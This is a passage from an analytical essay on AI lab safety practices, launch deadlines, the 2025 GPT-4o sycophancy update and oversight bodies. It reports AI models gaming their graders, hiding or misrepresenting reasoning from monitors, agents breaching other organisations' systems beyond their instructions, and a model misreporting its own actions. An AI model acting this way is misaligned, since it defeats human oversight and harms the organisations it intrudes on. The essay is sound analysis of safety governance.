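The claim about deadlines assumes that companies short of money choose methods they understand less well. In *Missing Novelty in Drug Development* (2022), Krieger, Li and Papanikolaou found something closer to the opposite among drug companies. They measured each drug candidate's novelty by comparing its chemical structure with those of earlier candidates. Novel candidates were less likely to win FDA approval, but their patents were more valuable.

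One study examined the effect of extra money using a 2003 law under which Medicare, the US health programme for older people, began to cover prescription drugs. The law enriched companies that already sold many drugs to older patients and had years of patent protection left on them, for reasons unrelated to the quality of their new research. These companies then developed more drugs than other companies did, and most of the additional candidates were novel.

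Companies with little cash to spare prefer compounds that resemble ones they know, probably because outside money is expensive and a failed project can leave them needing more of it. Familiar compounds are also usually easier to assess, since researchers have already seen how similar molecules behave in people. Guedj and Scharfstein found that young companies with more cash persisted with weak drugs, while this study found a benefit from extra money. Neither supports the idea that scarcity pushes companies towards unfamiliar compounds.

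The evidence covers companies that already had drugs on the market, so it may not apply to a start-up with three months of cash. Such a start-up will close unless something changes, so its founders lose little more if a gamble fails. Novelty is also different from being hard to verify. A novel compound has to go through the same trials as a familiar one, whereas a driverless-car company that adopts end-to-end learning can no longer run some of the tests that were open to it before.

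The 510(k) route also gives companies a reason to choose familiar designs, because a company that can point to a similar device may avoid the cost of a trial. For an AI device, the familiar design can therefore be the one with the least clinical evidence. A company that adds a neural network to an established type of scanner may not need a patient trial, whereas IDx needed one because its product was new.

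## AI laboratories

IDx could calculate an upper limit on how often its software missed diabetic eye disease because specialists could determine which patients had it. OpenAI and Anthropic, which develop general-purpose AI models, can't do the same for harmful behaviour. People use the same model to write software, ask about symptoms and talk through a divorce, and researchers have no agreed test for whether it will behave well in a situation nobody has tried. A laboratory with no deadline would still have this problem, so deadlines can explain only part of the missing evidence.

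### Why more time is not enough

The start-up with 20 trucks couldn't gather evidence quickly enough, but a chatbot can be tested much faster. A company with enough computers can put 300,000 questions to a model in a day, and if none of the answers is harmful, the rule of three puts the rate of harmful answers below one in 100,000. But that limit holds only for questions like the ones in the test, and someone has to judge all 300,000 answers. Even a rate of one in 100,000 may be too high. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in spring 2025, so if each had one conversation a week, that rate would mean 5,000 harmful conversations every week.

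Developers therefore rely on generalisation, in which good behaviour carries over from training to situations that training didn't cover. Much of that training is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a scoring system rates them, and the developer adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more likely. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as its developers intend, "often generalizes poorly". Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which studies what happens inside models, found that efforts to shape the character of the company's model Claude often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Good results in the contexts that Anthropic tests are therefore weak evidence of how Claude will behave in others.

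Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer training from human feedback, raised a related worry in the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He fears that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading, as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). A model that has learned to do this will also do well on any test that resembles the grading, however many times the company runs the test.

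Developers have had one useful check on this because many models write out their reasoning before they answer. The written reasoning lets people inspect a step between input and action, as the separate detector and planner do in a modular driving system. But Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's researchers are now trying to monitor models' internal activity directly.

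Current models may still behave well most of the time. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which a researcher adapted from a document for colleagues at Anthropic, describes most current language models as pretty well aligned. That judgement may be right about today's models but may tell us little about much more capable ones.

How much a later launch would help depends on what making a model safe requires. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thinks that Anthropic's goal looks achievable if safety mainly requires careful operations and people who care about it, but that "things look rather grim for everyone" if the problems go well beyond that. Another month of work would make a model safer in the first case, but perhaps not in the second.

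### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, made the model flatter users and encourage their doubts, anger and impulses. The company had released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness in just under a year. For each, engineers tested many small adjustments separately, combined them into one model and evaluated the result.

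OpenAI's April update combined changes meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

In an example with invented numbers, an honest answer scores 8 on the primary signal and 5 on user feedback, and a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. Two proposed adjustments would each move a fifth of the total weight from the primary signal to user feedback.

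| Adjustments made | Weight on primary signal | Weight on user feedback | Honest answer scores | Flattering answer scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Either one | 80% | 20% | 7.4 | 6.6 |
| Both | 60% | 40% | 6.8 | 7.2 |

Training still favours honesty with either adjustment alone but favours flattery with both, so an engineer who tests them separately will find nothing wrong. Training starts to favour flattery once feedback has more than a third of the weight, and an engineer can find that point only by testing the combined model for flattery.

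OpenAI tested the combined model before launch, but those checks included no test for flattery, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The model generally did well on the company's standard sets of test questions, which covered subjects such as maths, coding and personality. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. OpenAI also had tests for deception and made-up answers, but used them more to track progress than to stop a release.

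The company then gave the model to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old version. The users trying the new model seemed to like it. But the comparison relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that had helped to train the model. If users reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will flatter them, and the flattery will look like an improvement in a test based on their ratings.

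Only OpenAI's expert testers noticed anything wrong. They talk to each new model in what the company calls "vibe checks", and some said this model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Others were more concerned about changes in tone and style, and nobody specifically asked the testers to look for flattery. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back a model with good scores because of a few people's impressions. It launched the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

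Some of the flattery was dangerous. Georgetown Law's *AI Sycophancy & OpenAI* reports that the updated model endorsed harmful statements. When someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, ChatGPT wrote them, according to a Bloomberg report retold in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*

OpenAI released the update over two days, starting on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Users had the faulty model for up to five days.

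Neither this account nor OpenAI's shorter *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, mentions a deadline, though a company explaining a mistake has little reason to volunteer that it was in a hurry. But OpenAI had little to lose by waiting, since the previous version was working and the company expected the update to be fairly subtle. Misplaced confidence in its measurements is a better explanation for the release than a deadline.

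The pace of releases may have had an indirect effect, however. In its shorter account, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", and that it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Ratings arrive within seconds, but a company needs months to find out whether a chatbot has left people better off. A team that releases an update every ten weeks can't wait that long, so it will be tempted to train on ratings instead. This explanation would fit the claim about deadlines fairly well, but OpenAI does not give it.

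The update also does not meet the standard for method substitution, because OpenAI could have tested its training change for flattery, an important side effect, but did not. Researchers had published ways of measuring flattery by 2023, and OpenAI began adding such tests to its launch process after the rollback. It also decided that behaviour problems could block a launch even when the only evidence was a tester's impression.

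### Days instead of months

A launch date shortened the safety testing of the original GPT-4o. The Washington Post reported that the tests took a single week, and that before they began, OpenAI's leaders had set a launch date in May 2024 and invited staff to a party to celebrate it. Employees invited to a launch party before testing starts can reasonably suspect that the company doesn't expect the tests to change anything.

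The Financial Times reported that testers had days to test o3, compared with six months for GPT-4, which suggests that testing periods became even shorter for some testers in 2025. One person who had worked on GPT-4 told the newspaper that testers had found some dangerous capabilities only after two months. As a rough illustration, if a capability takes testers 60 days to find on average, and their chance of finding it is the same each day, they have a 95 percent chance of finding it within six months but only an 11 percent chance within a week.

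Calendar time exaggerates the difference, because OpenAI had automated many of its tests by 2025. If automation let testers work ten times as fast, their chance of finding the capability in a week would rise to 69 percent. But automated tests mostly check for things people have already thought of, and the capabilities that took two months to find were presumably harder to anticipate.

Outside evaluators had similar complaints. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, wrote in its April 2025 report on o3 that it had tested the model in a relatively short time and with only simple supporting software. It expected more effort to have drawn better performance from the model. Its results were therefore closer to a lower limit on what o3 could do than to the upper limit needed for a safety decision.

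The situation in 2026 is less clear. Apollo Research described late access as common until recently, which implies that access has started to improve. OpenAI says it is expanding its work with outside evaluators. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that OpenAI also shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra that autumn after the model failed the company's own safety tests. This shows that OpenAI does not always put the launch date first.

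More testing time would not have caught everything. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for long-running tasks, during limited use by the company's own staff, failed in new ways that existing tests had not captured. A long task gives a model more opportunities to do something unwanted, so a test made of short tasks may miss these failures even if the company runs it for a year.

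### Release, observe and repair

OpenAI responds to the limits of testing with iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, watching what goes wrong and fixing it before building the next one. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company changed its mind after previously expecting a sudden leap to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most things at least as well as people. If that were right, developers would have only one chance and should treat current systems with much more caution than their abilities seem to deserve. OpenAI says it took this approach in 2019, when it at first withheld its GPT-2 model for fear of misuse. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, so it thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one.

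The argument holds only if ordinary use reveals faults that tests miss, the damage before a repair is tolerable, and the lessons apply to the next model. Ordinary use of the GPT-4o update revealed such faults within days. After its long-running model failed, OpenAI paused access, used the failures to build new tests, added monitoring of entire tasks and then restored limited access. The first users of that model were the company's own staff, which was a sensible way to limit the damage, but the evidence came too late to protect them, as in a staged launch of driverless cars.

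Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, objected to the company's description of its own history. According to Fortune (2025), he also argued that its post shifts the burden of proof, so that a model is released unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. This matters most when tests are weak, because weak tests seldom produce such evidence, and in April 2025 OpenAI had only the impressions of a few testers.

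David Robinson, formerly in charge of OpenAI's safety reports, objected to iterative deployment itself in his October 2026 essay in The Atlantic, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that the approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures are getting bigger as systems become more capable. He pointed to an incident in which OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

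Robinson's objection is partly arithmetic. If a company makes ten releases a year and each has a 20 percent chance of containing a serious fault that the tests miss, it has only an 11 percent chance of getting through the year without one. If better tests halve the chance of missing a fault, but each fault does three times as much damage because the models are more capable, the expected damage still rises by half. Whether iterative deployment is reasonable therefore depends on how fast damage grows compared with how fast the company learns.

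OpenAI could reply that slower development also fails periodically, and that small early failures may prevent a large one later. This argument is good when the fault is something like flattery, which the company could reverse in a day. It is much weaker when the fault is a break-in at another company, because restoring the previous model doesn't undo it.

Robinson wants AI companies to operate more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with layers of redundancy and slow, careful planning. Constantin quotes him as saying, "AI companies don't know how – but other people do." He wrote that he never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience making aircraft or reactors safe.

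Those industries may have only part of the answer. Their engineers can usually say what a failure is and measure how often a pump or valve breaks, but Robinson himself called the AI industry's measures of how well its systems match human values "coarse". Redundancy may also help less with AI, because a monitor that is itself an AI model may have the same blind spots as the model it watches. But much of what he recommends, such as planning for human error and keeping agents away from other companies' systems, can be done without solving those problems.

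OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models "don't become more capable than we can safely manage and secure". It said it was strengthening security in its research and testing environments and improving its monitoring to detect problems earlier in training. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) mentions that the company had paused training at the time.

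Robinson knew the launch process well and praised his former colleagues' intelligence and effort, so his testimony deserves more weight than a general complaint. He acknowledged hiring a public relations firm, though he wrote that the decision to speak was his alone. The published quotations include no example of a test that OpenAI dropped to meet a particular date.

### Models that stay inside the company

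A launch date matters less if a model can do harm before launch. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, Axios, 24 November 2026) reports that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their most powerful internal models can be safely released. The report draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates, who said the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

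Some of the employees think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models altogether. Another proposal is to keep the strongest models for internal use and offer outsiders narrower products built on them. This would remove the pressure of a public launch, but not the risk. According to Mills, unreleased models caused the Hugging Face breach and some of the industry's other most shocking incidents. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". The company said it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow more work on security.

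The report is useful evidence of what employees fear, but the sources are anonymous and Axios doesn't say what share of the companies' staff they represent. It also indicates that the companies had not released those models by late November, which suggests that launch dates don't always override doubts about safety.

### Rivalry and the need for money

In their testimony, people from AI companies mostly blame competition. The Financial Times's sources said it was why OpenAI hurried o3. OpenAI had announced GPT-4o the day before Google's annual developer conference, which may have been a coincidence but is hard to explain by a funding round. *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Steven Adler, a safety researcher who left OpenAI, called the race towards AGI a "very risky gamble". Adler argued that even a laboratory that wants to act responsibly faces rivals who can cut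 corners to catch up, which pushes everyone to speed up.

Other statements are about commercial priorities in general. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reports that Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on alignment, resigned in the week of the GPT-4o launch and wrote that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". The employees who spoke to Mills feared that executives would choose profits over safety. A company may want profits to impress investors, to beat a rival or simply because it is a business, and the reason is not clear from either statement.

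There is much less evidence of funding deadlines of the kind start-ups face. None of these employees describes a laboratory weeks from running out of cash, as Theranos was in 2013. OpenAI did accept a deadline when it raised $6.6 billion in October 2024, because investors could reportedly ask for their money back if it didn't restructure as a for-profit company within two years. But it could have changed its legal form without releasing any model early.

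Rivalry and funding can still reinforce each other. Training a leading model is very expensive, and investors who compare laboratories may give less to one that has fallen behind. Anthropic has gone public, so shareholders can make that comparison every day. Researchers might separate the two pressures by checking whether companies shorten their tests after a competitor's release or before they raise money.

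Funding pressure and competition need different remedies. A company with five years of cash can ignore its next funding round, but it may still rush if a rival is about to launch. Slowing down together would ease the pressure from rivals. Constantin reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for the industry to do this, with support from OpenAI's Sam Altman. This suggests that they see competition as the main obstacle, although executives may also find it easier to blame their rivals than their investors.

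### Did laboratories choose methods they couldn't check?

Much of the evidence about haste concerns testing or general priorities. The table separates it from the evidence about technique.

| Evidence | What it concerns | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o launch, 2024 | Testing | A launch date set by OpenAI's leaders |
| o3, 2025 | Testing | Competition |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | A new training signal, and a missing test | Good test scores and users' approval |
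| Claude Opus 4.6, 2026 | The tools used for testing | Time pressure |
| Robinson's essay, 2026 | General care, staffing and culture | One launch after another |
| Mills, 2026 | Training practices, and control of unreleased models | More capable models |

The statements in Mills about training come closest to the fourth premise. According to the article, some practices make models faster and more capable but also increase the risk, and reinforcement learning is one of the techniques behind the rapid progress. As models become more capable, they also get better at gaming their rewards, including by getting round safety measures when cheating raises the score. The companies could use less of this training or stop training stronger models, as some insiders want, but they continue because it works. Even a laboratory with no launch date and no rival would be tempted by a method that could help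 to prove the Riemann hypothesis, as an unreleased version of Claude did.

The decline of readable reasoning may be another case. A laboratory that gave it up to get a better model sooner would be making much the same choice as a driverless-car company that replaced separate components with one network. Sources told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Neither that article nor Lindsey's describes anyone deciding to give up readable reasoning. Its decline may be a side effect of making models more capable, in which case the laboratories had no easier-to-check version of the same model to reject.

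An internal document could settle whether a launch date affected a laboratory's choice of method if it showed that the laboratory knew how to keep a model's reasoning readable, expected this to take several more months, and decided against it to launch on time.

A deadline might also keep a laboratory using a method it can't verify, even if the deadline had nothing to do with why the laboratory adopted it. Robinson considered staying at OpenAI to fight for changes to its staffing and culture, but wrote in his essay that he and his colleagues were so busy that "we seldom had the chance to consider big changes". He was not writing about training methods, but the same could easily apply to them, because replacing a familiar method with one that people can check takes time that a team preparing its next launch doesn't have.

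## Rules and bodies that can stop a launch

A team that is too busy to question its methods may still have to stop if somebody else has the power to refuse. A release gate is a condition that a company must meet before launch, with a named person or body able to say no. Four questions help to predict whether a gate will hold when a launch date is close:

1. Who can refuse?
2. Does refusing cost them money?
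3. Can the company change the rule when it starts to bind?
4. Has the gate ever stopped anything?

The FDA did well on all four questions when Neuralink first asked to test its implant in people. Its officials could refuse, they lost no money by refusing, Neuralink couldn't rewrite the rules, and the agency did turn the request down. The fourth question, whether a body has actually refused, deserves the most weight because a body can do well on the other three and never use its power. But a body that has never refused may only have seen good products, so a lack of refusals doesn't show whether it would stop a bad one.

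A rule or body that can stop a launch can affect the choice of method only if engineers know, when they choose, what evidence it will require. IDx knew it would need a trial, so it built software it could freeze and test.

### OpenAI's pause in August 2026

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the company's policy for deciding when a model is safe to develop and release. Its highest threshold is Critical. A model reaches it in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. An internal advisory group judges whether a model has crossed a threshold, and the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision.

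People at OpenAI passed up two chances to stop the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. This account comes from Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign whose members criticised OpenAI's restructuring as a for-profit company, and is based on OpenAI's technical report. On 27 June, responders linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required". On 4 July, the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later.

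After the break-in, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and put its largest planned training run of this kind on hold, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026). It cited the break-in and early evidence that its next model, Astra, might be Critical.

Stopping was expensive. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" and estimated that its new monitoring needed computing power equal to about 20 percent of what it monitored. Experts put the computing cost of investigating the break-in at $4 million to $15 million, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI also trailed its main rival, Anthropic, with annual revenue of about $40 billion against more than $65 billion, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* (2026), citing TIME. The eWeek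 article also noted that OpenAI was preparing for a possible public share offering by 2027. Because the executives had strong reasons not to pause, their decision to do so is better evidence that they were worried.

The pause was also short. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were good enough for release. Astra came out on 3 September (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026), 27 days after OpenAI had said it was slowing the release.

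In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of cleverly disguised requests for forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In simulations that tempted a model to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving its task, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so 56 percent of the time and Astra never did. If OpenAI had run 300 of these simulations, the rule of three would put Astra's rate below 1 percent, but only in similar situations. The delay can't be the only cause of the improvement, because OpenAI also attributes Astra's behaviour to several long-running research projects.

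The framework does worst on the third question. According to Not For Private Gain, it set no safeguards for Critical models, and OpenAI had intended to add them before any model reached that level. OpenAI had not updated the framework since April 2025, so it worked out the requirements while Astra was on hold. A company that writes the requirements for a nearly finished model already has a good idea of what that model can pass, though OpenAI could fairly reply that nobody in 2025 could have specified the right defences for a model built in 2026. The April 2025 version also allows OpenAI to "adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protections, according to *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025).

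The law gives outsiders little power to enforce OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document to comply with California's AI safety law, SB 53, and with EU rules. OpenAI can be fined for violating that document, but Not For Private Gain points out that it omits the framework's promise to stop development at the Critical level. SB 53 also limits fines to $1 million per violation, which OpenAI earns in about 13 minutes at $40 billion a year.

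OpenAI's cancellation of the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the next version, is clearer evidence that safety tests can stop a launch. The company had aimed for an October debut, according to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026). Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had become worse in two ways: it was not always honest about what it had done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI did not shorten the tests or lower the standard so that it could release the model.

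OpenAI made that decision under unusual scrutiny. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company announced it the day before AI executives were due at the White House, and a week after pausing training of its most advanced models for a second time. The second pause followed OpenAI's disclosure that agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without authorisation. We can't tell whether OpenAI would have cancelled the release under less scrutiny.

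OpenAI's new rules for training are more relevant to the choice of method than either release decision. When its monitoring raises the most serious kind of alert, OpenAI expects staff to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, as Miles Brundage had argued releases should. OpenAI also says it now requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, when engineers can still change their approach.

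These rules may already have allowed a method that is harder to verify. Not For Private Gain mentions a rumour that Astra uses a technique that makes it smarter and cheaper to run but harder to monitor. If the rumour is true, OpenAI kept the technique and added monitors around the model.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its equivalent of the Preparedness Framework. From 2023, the policy committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put the required protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) removed that commitment when it took effect on 24 February.

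Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. It now recommends the stricter protections to the whole industry but doesn't promise to adopt them alone. It will still delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead over its rivals, or strong evidence that all rivals with such models can show they have contained the risk.

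Under the policy, Anthropic also promises to keep existing protections and to publish a report on risks every three to six months. The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who is an employee, approve each report and decide whether development can go ahead. The board normally hears about the decision afterwards. Its explicit approval is needed only if Anthropic's case depends heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway.

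In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund were at first mainly concerned about the lost commitment. They thought the commitment had put more of Anthropic's reputation at risk, and that dropping it made the release of models with unacceptable risks more likely. They also worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

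But they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, partly because of a footnote in the old policy. From the second version on, it allowed Anthropic to lower its protections if a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise the policy, though people easily got the impression that it had bound itself. The old promise was therefore weaker on the third question than it looked.

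The old policy could also discourage honesty, because if crossing a threshold forces a company to pause, the people who decide whether a model has crossed it have a reason to say it hasn't. Williams and Freund eventually concluded that it is better to be open about constraints than to keep promises nobody will follow. They still criticise Anthropic for largely grading its own work, and argue that if competition is the real obstacle, the company should push harder for regulation.

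Anthropic can still change the policy fairly easily. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them. The changelog of a later version lists four more revisions by 8 July. These may not all have weakened the policy, but a team planning a two-year project could not rely on the rules staying the same.

Anthropic paused some training six months after dropping its promise to pause. It said it needed time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its isolated test environments, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). In mid-August it was still saying that no pause was necessary if it followed its safeguards, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused after their models broke into other organisations' systems, although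 only OpenAI's policy still promised to stop. The break-ins probably influenced both companies more than their written policies did.

Anthropic considers the old policy a successful "forcing function", meaning that it made the company finish safety work that might otherwise have lost out to commercial priorities. It did this without stopping a launch, so a rule that can block launches can affect what engineers work on long before anyone has to invoke it.

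### Boards that can overrule the company

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more formal power than any other company body discussed here. It belongs to the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the business. Under an agreement with Delaware's attorney general, the committee can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit it, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). On safety and security issues, directors of the business may consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

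This arrangement would be harder for OpenAI to change than the Preparedness Framework, because OpenAI must give the attorney general advance notice of significant governance changes. Money could still influence the committee, because the foundation owns a stake in the business worth close to $200 billion. A delay that cut OpenAI's value by 1 percent would cost the foundation about $2 billion on paper. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found that every foundation director except Zico Kolter, the committee's chair, also sat on the board of the business.

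The committee has used its power. In sworn testimony in May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Kolter said there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that the committee had met no pushback and that its requests for more information had delayed other models. The public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. It is also unclear whether the committee knew about OpenAI's earlier containment failures before the Hugging Face break-in. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they have dedicated staff.

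Paul Christiano joined the committee in September. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he estimated the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4 percent in the next year and 15 percent in the next three. He doesn't think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. A member with those views is presumably more willing than most to refuse a launch. But he asks outsiders to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results", which they can't do while the committee's decisions are secret. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra less than three weeks after he joined, but attributed the decision to its researchers' concerns.

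Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust acts mainly by appointing board members. When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, the company said that the trustees would have no financial stake in it and would gain the power to elect a majority of its board. A large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Under version 3.0 of the scaling policy, Anthropic must send the trust its risk reports and consult it about changes to the policy. The trust must also approve any report that relies heavily on the risks from competitors' models.

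None of this lets the trustees stop an ordinary launch directly. They could appoint directors who would, but that takes time, and a launch decision may take only days. There seems to be no public record of the trust delaying a model. The trust may have influenced decisions privately, and if Anthropic followed its own rules, it consulted the trust about policy changes, but outsiders cannot check how much difference that made.

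### Government orders and permits

In June 2026 the US government intervened in releases by both companies. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The officials who gave the order lost no revenue from it, and Anthropic couldn't change the rule. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July.

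Later that month, the government asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 first to a short list of trusted partners. Sam Altman told staff that officials would be "approving access customer by customer", according to Stan (2026), *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The request came out of talks with two White House offices that handle cybersecurity and science policy. Officials there were worried about what people might do with such a capable model, not about whether OpenAI had rushed its testing.

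A voluntary framework also gives the government access to leading models for up to 30 days before release. The executive order behind it disclaims any licensing requirement, so officials can examine a model but formally can't block its release. Lawfare still describes this as a licensing system in practice, because a company that has seen the government withdraw a rival's models may not feel free to ignore a request.

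After officials briefed companies on the framework in August, the companies still did not know how long a review would take or who would carry it out, and the framework did not define which models or risks were serious enough to qualify, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Officials can stop a launch without publishing their criteria, but they can't steer engineers toward methods that are easier to check unless the engineers know what they will have to show.

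Permits for driverless vehicles are more predictable. California sets out what a company must do to test cars, to remove the driver and to carry paying passengers. It can also suspend a permit after launch if the cars become an unreasonable danger, as it did with Cruise's, which is useful when the most important evidence comes from ordinary traffic. But the state depends on truthful reports from the company, which Cruise failed to provide.

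A company can also avoid a strict state's rules by moving to another state. In December 2016, California revoked the registrations of 16 Uber test cars because the company had refused to apply for a permit. Uber moved its cars to Arizona, 15 months before the crash in Tempe. California's rules probably explain why Tesla keeps drivers in its robotaxis there, but most of the fleet operates in other states. A national rule would prevent companies from avoiding regulation by changing states, though AI companies could still complain about competition from abroad.

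### Outside assessors and employees

An outside assessor can examine a safety case, inspect a company's procedures or test its product. The company usually chooses and pays the assessor, so an assessor who is too critical may lose the next contract. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when actual emissions were above it. The researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors reported more accurately, and the factories polluted less.

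AI companies have not gone that far. Under version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic selects its own reviewers in consultation with the board and the trust. Reviewers must not have a financial interest in the company, and their income shouldn't depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. The policy doesn't specify who pays them. It requires an outside review only if a report covers an extremely capable model and leaves out information an outside researcher would need to judge the risk.

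A negative review wouldn't stop a launch by itself. The reviewers publish their criticism, which could embarrass Anthropic, but the policy doesn't require the company to act on it. The review may also come too late, because Anthropic publishes risk reports on a regular schedule rather than before each launch. A separate yearly audit checks whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether its decisions were safe.

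METR has said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, so it has fewer financial reasons to be lenient. It investigated the Hugging Face break-in with another research group, and Anthropic agreed to an independent review by METR after its own incidents. But METR depends on the companies for access to their models and records, and it can't block a launch either.

Business partners sometimes have power over a launch that assessors lack. Paccar, for example, got Aurora to put an observer back in its trucks even though Aurora had completed its safety case. An insurer or a large customer could likewise insist that an assessor it chose approve a safety case. But a partner may also want the launch, as Walgreens did with Theranos.

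Employees often know about problems first, but they can seldom stop a launch. Legal protection would have made it less risky for Robbie Miller at Uber or Adam Rosendorff at Theranos to go to a regulator, but neither could have stopped his company's launch. SB 53 protects some employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks. In its policy, Anthropic adds anonymous reporting and says it won't use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns.

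The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra began with concerns from OpenAI's researchers. The researchers had test results to support their concerns, unlike the testers who had doubts about the flattering version of GPT-4o, and their managers had just dealt with a serious break-in. Protecting employees who report concerns is therefore more useful when someone with the power to refuse a launch has to hear their reports.

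### Three objections

Launch checks can create deadlines of their own. The government has up to 30 days with a new model, and Anthropic asks outside reviewers to comment on its reports within 30 days. The FDA's experience suggests that reviewers hurry as a time limit approaches. Anthropic saw a similar effect internally when its policy required a full set of tests after every three months of improvements to a model. In 2024 it extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had forced teams to prioritize frequent testing.

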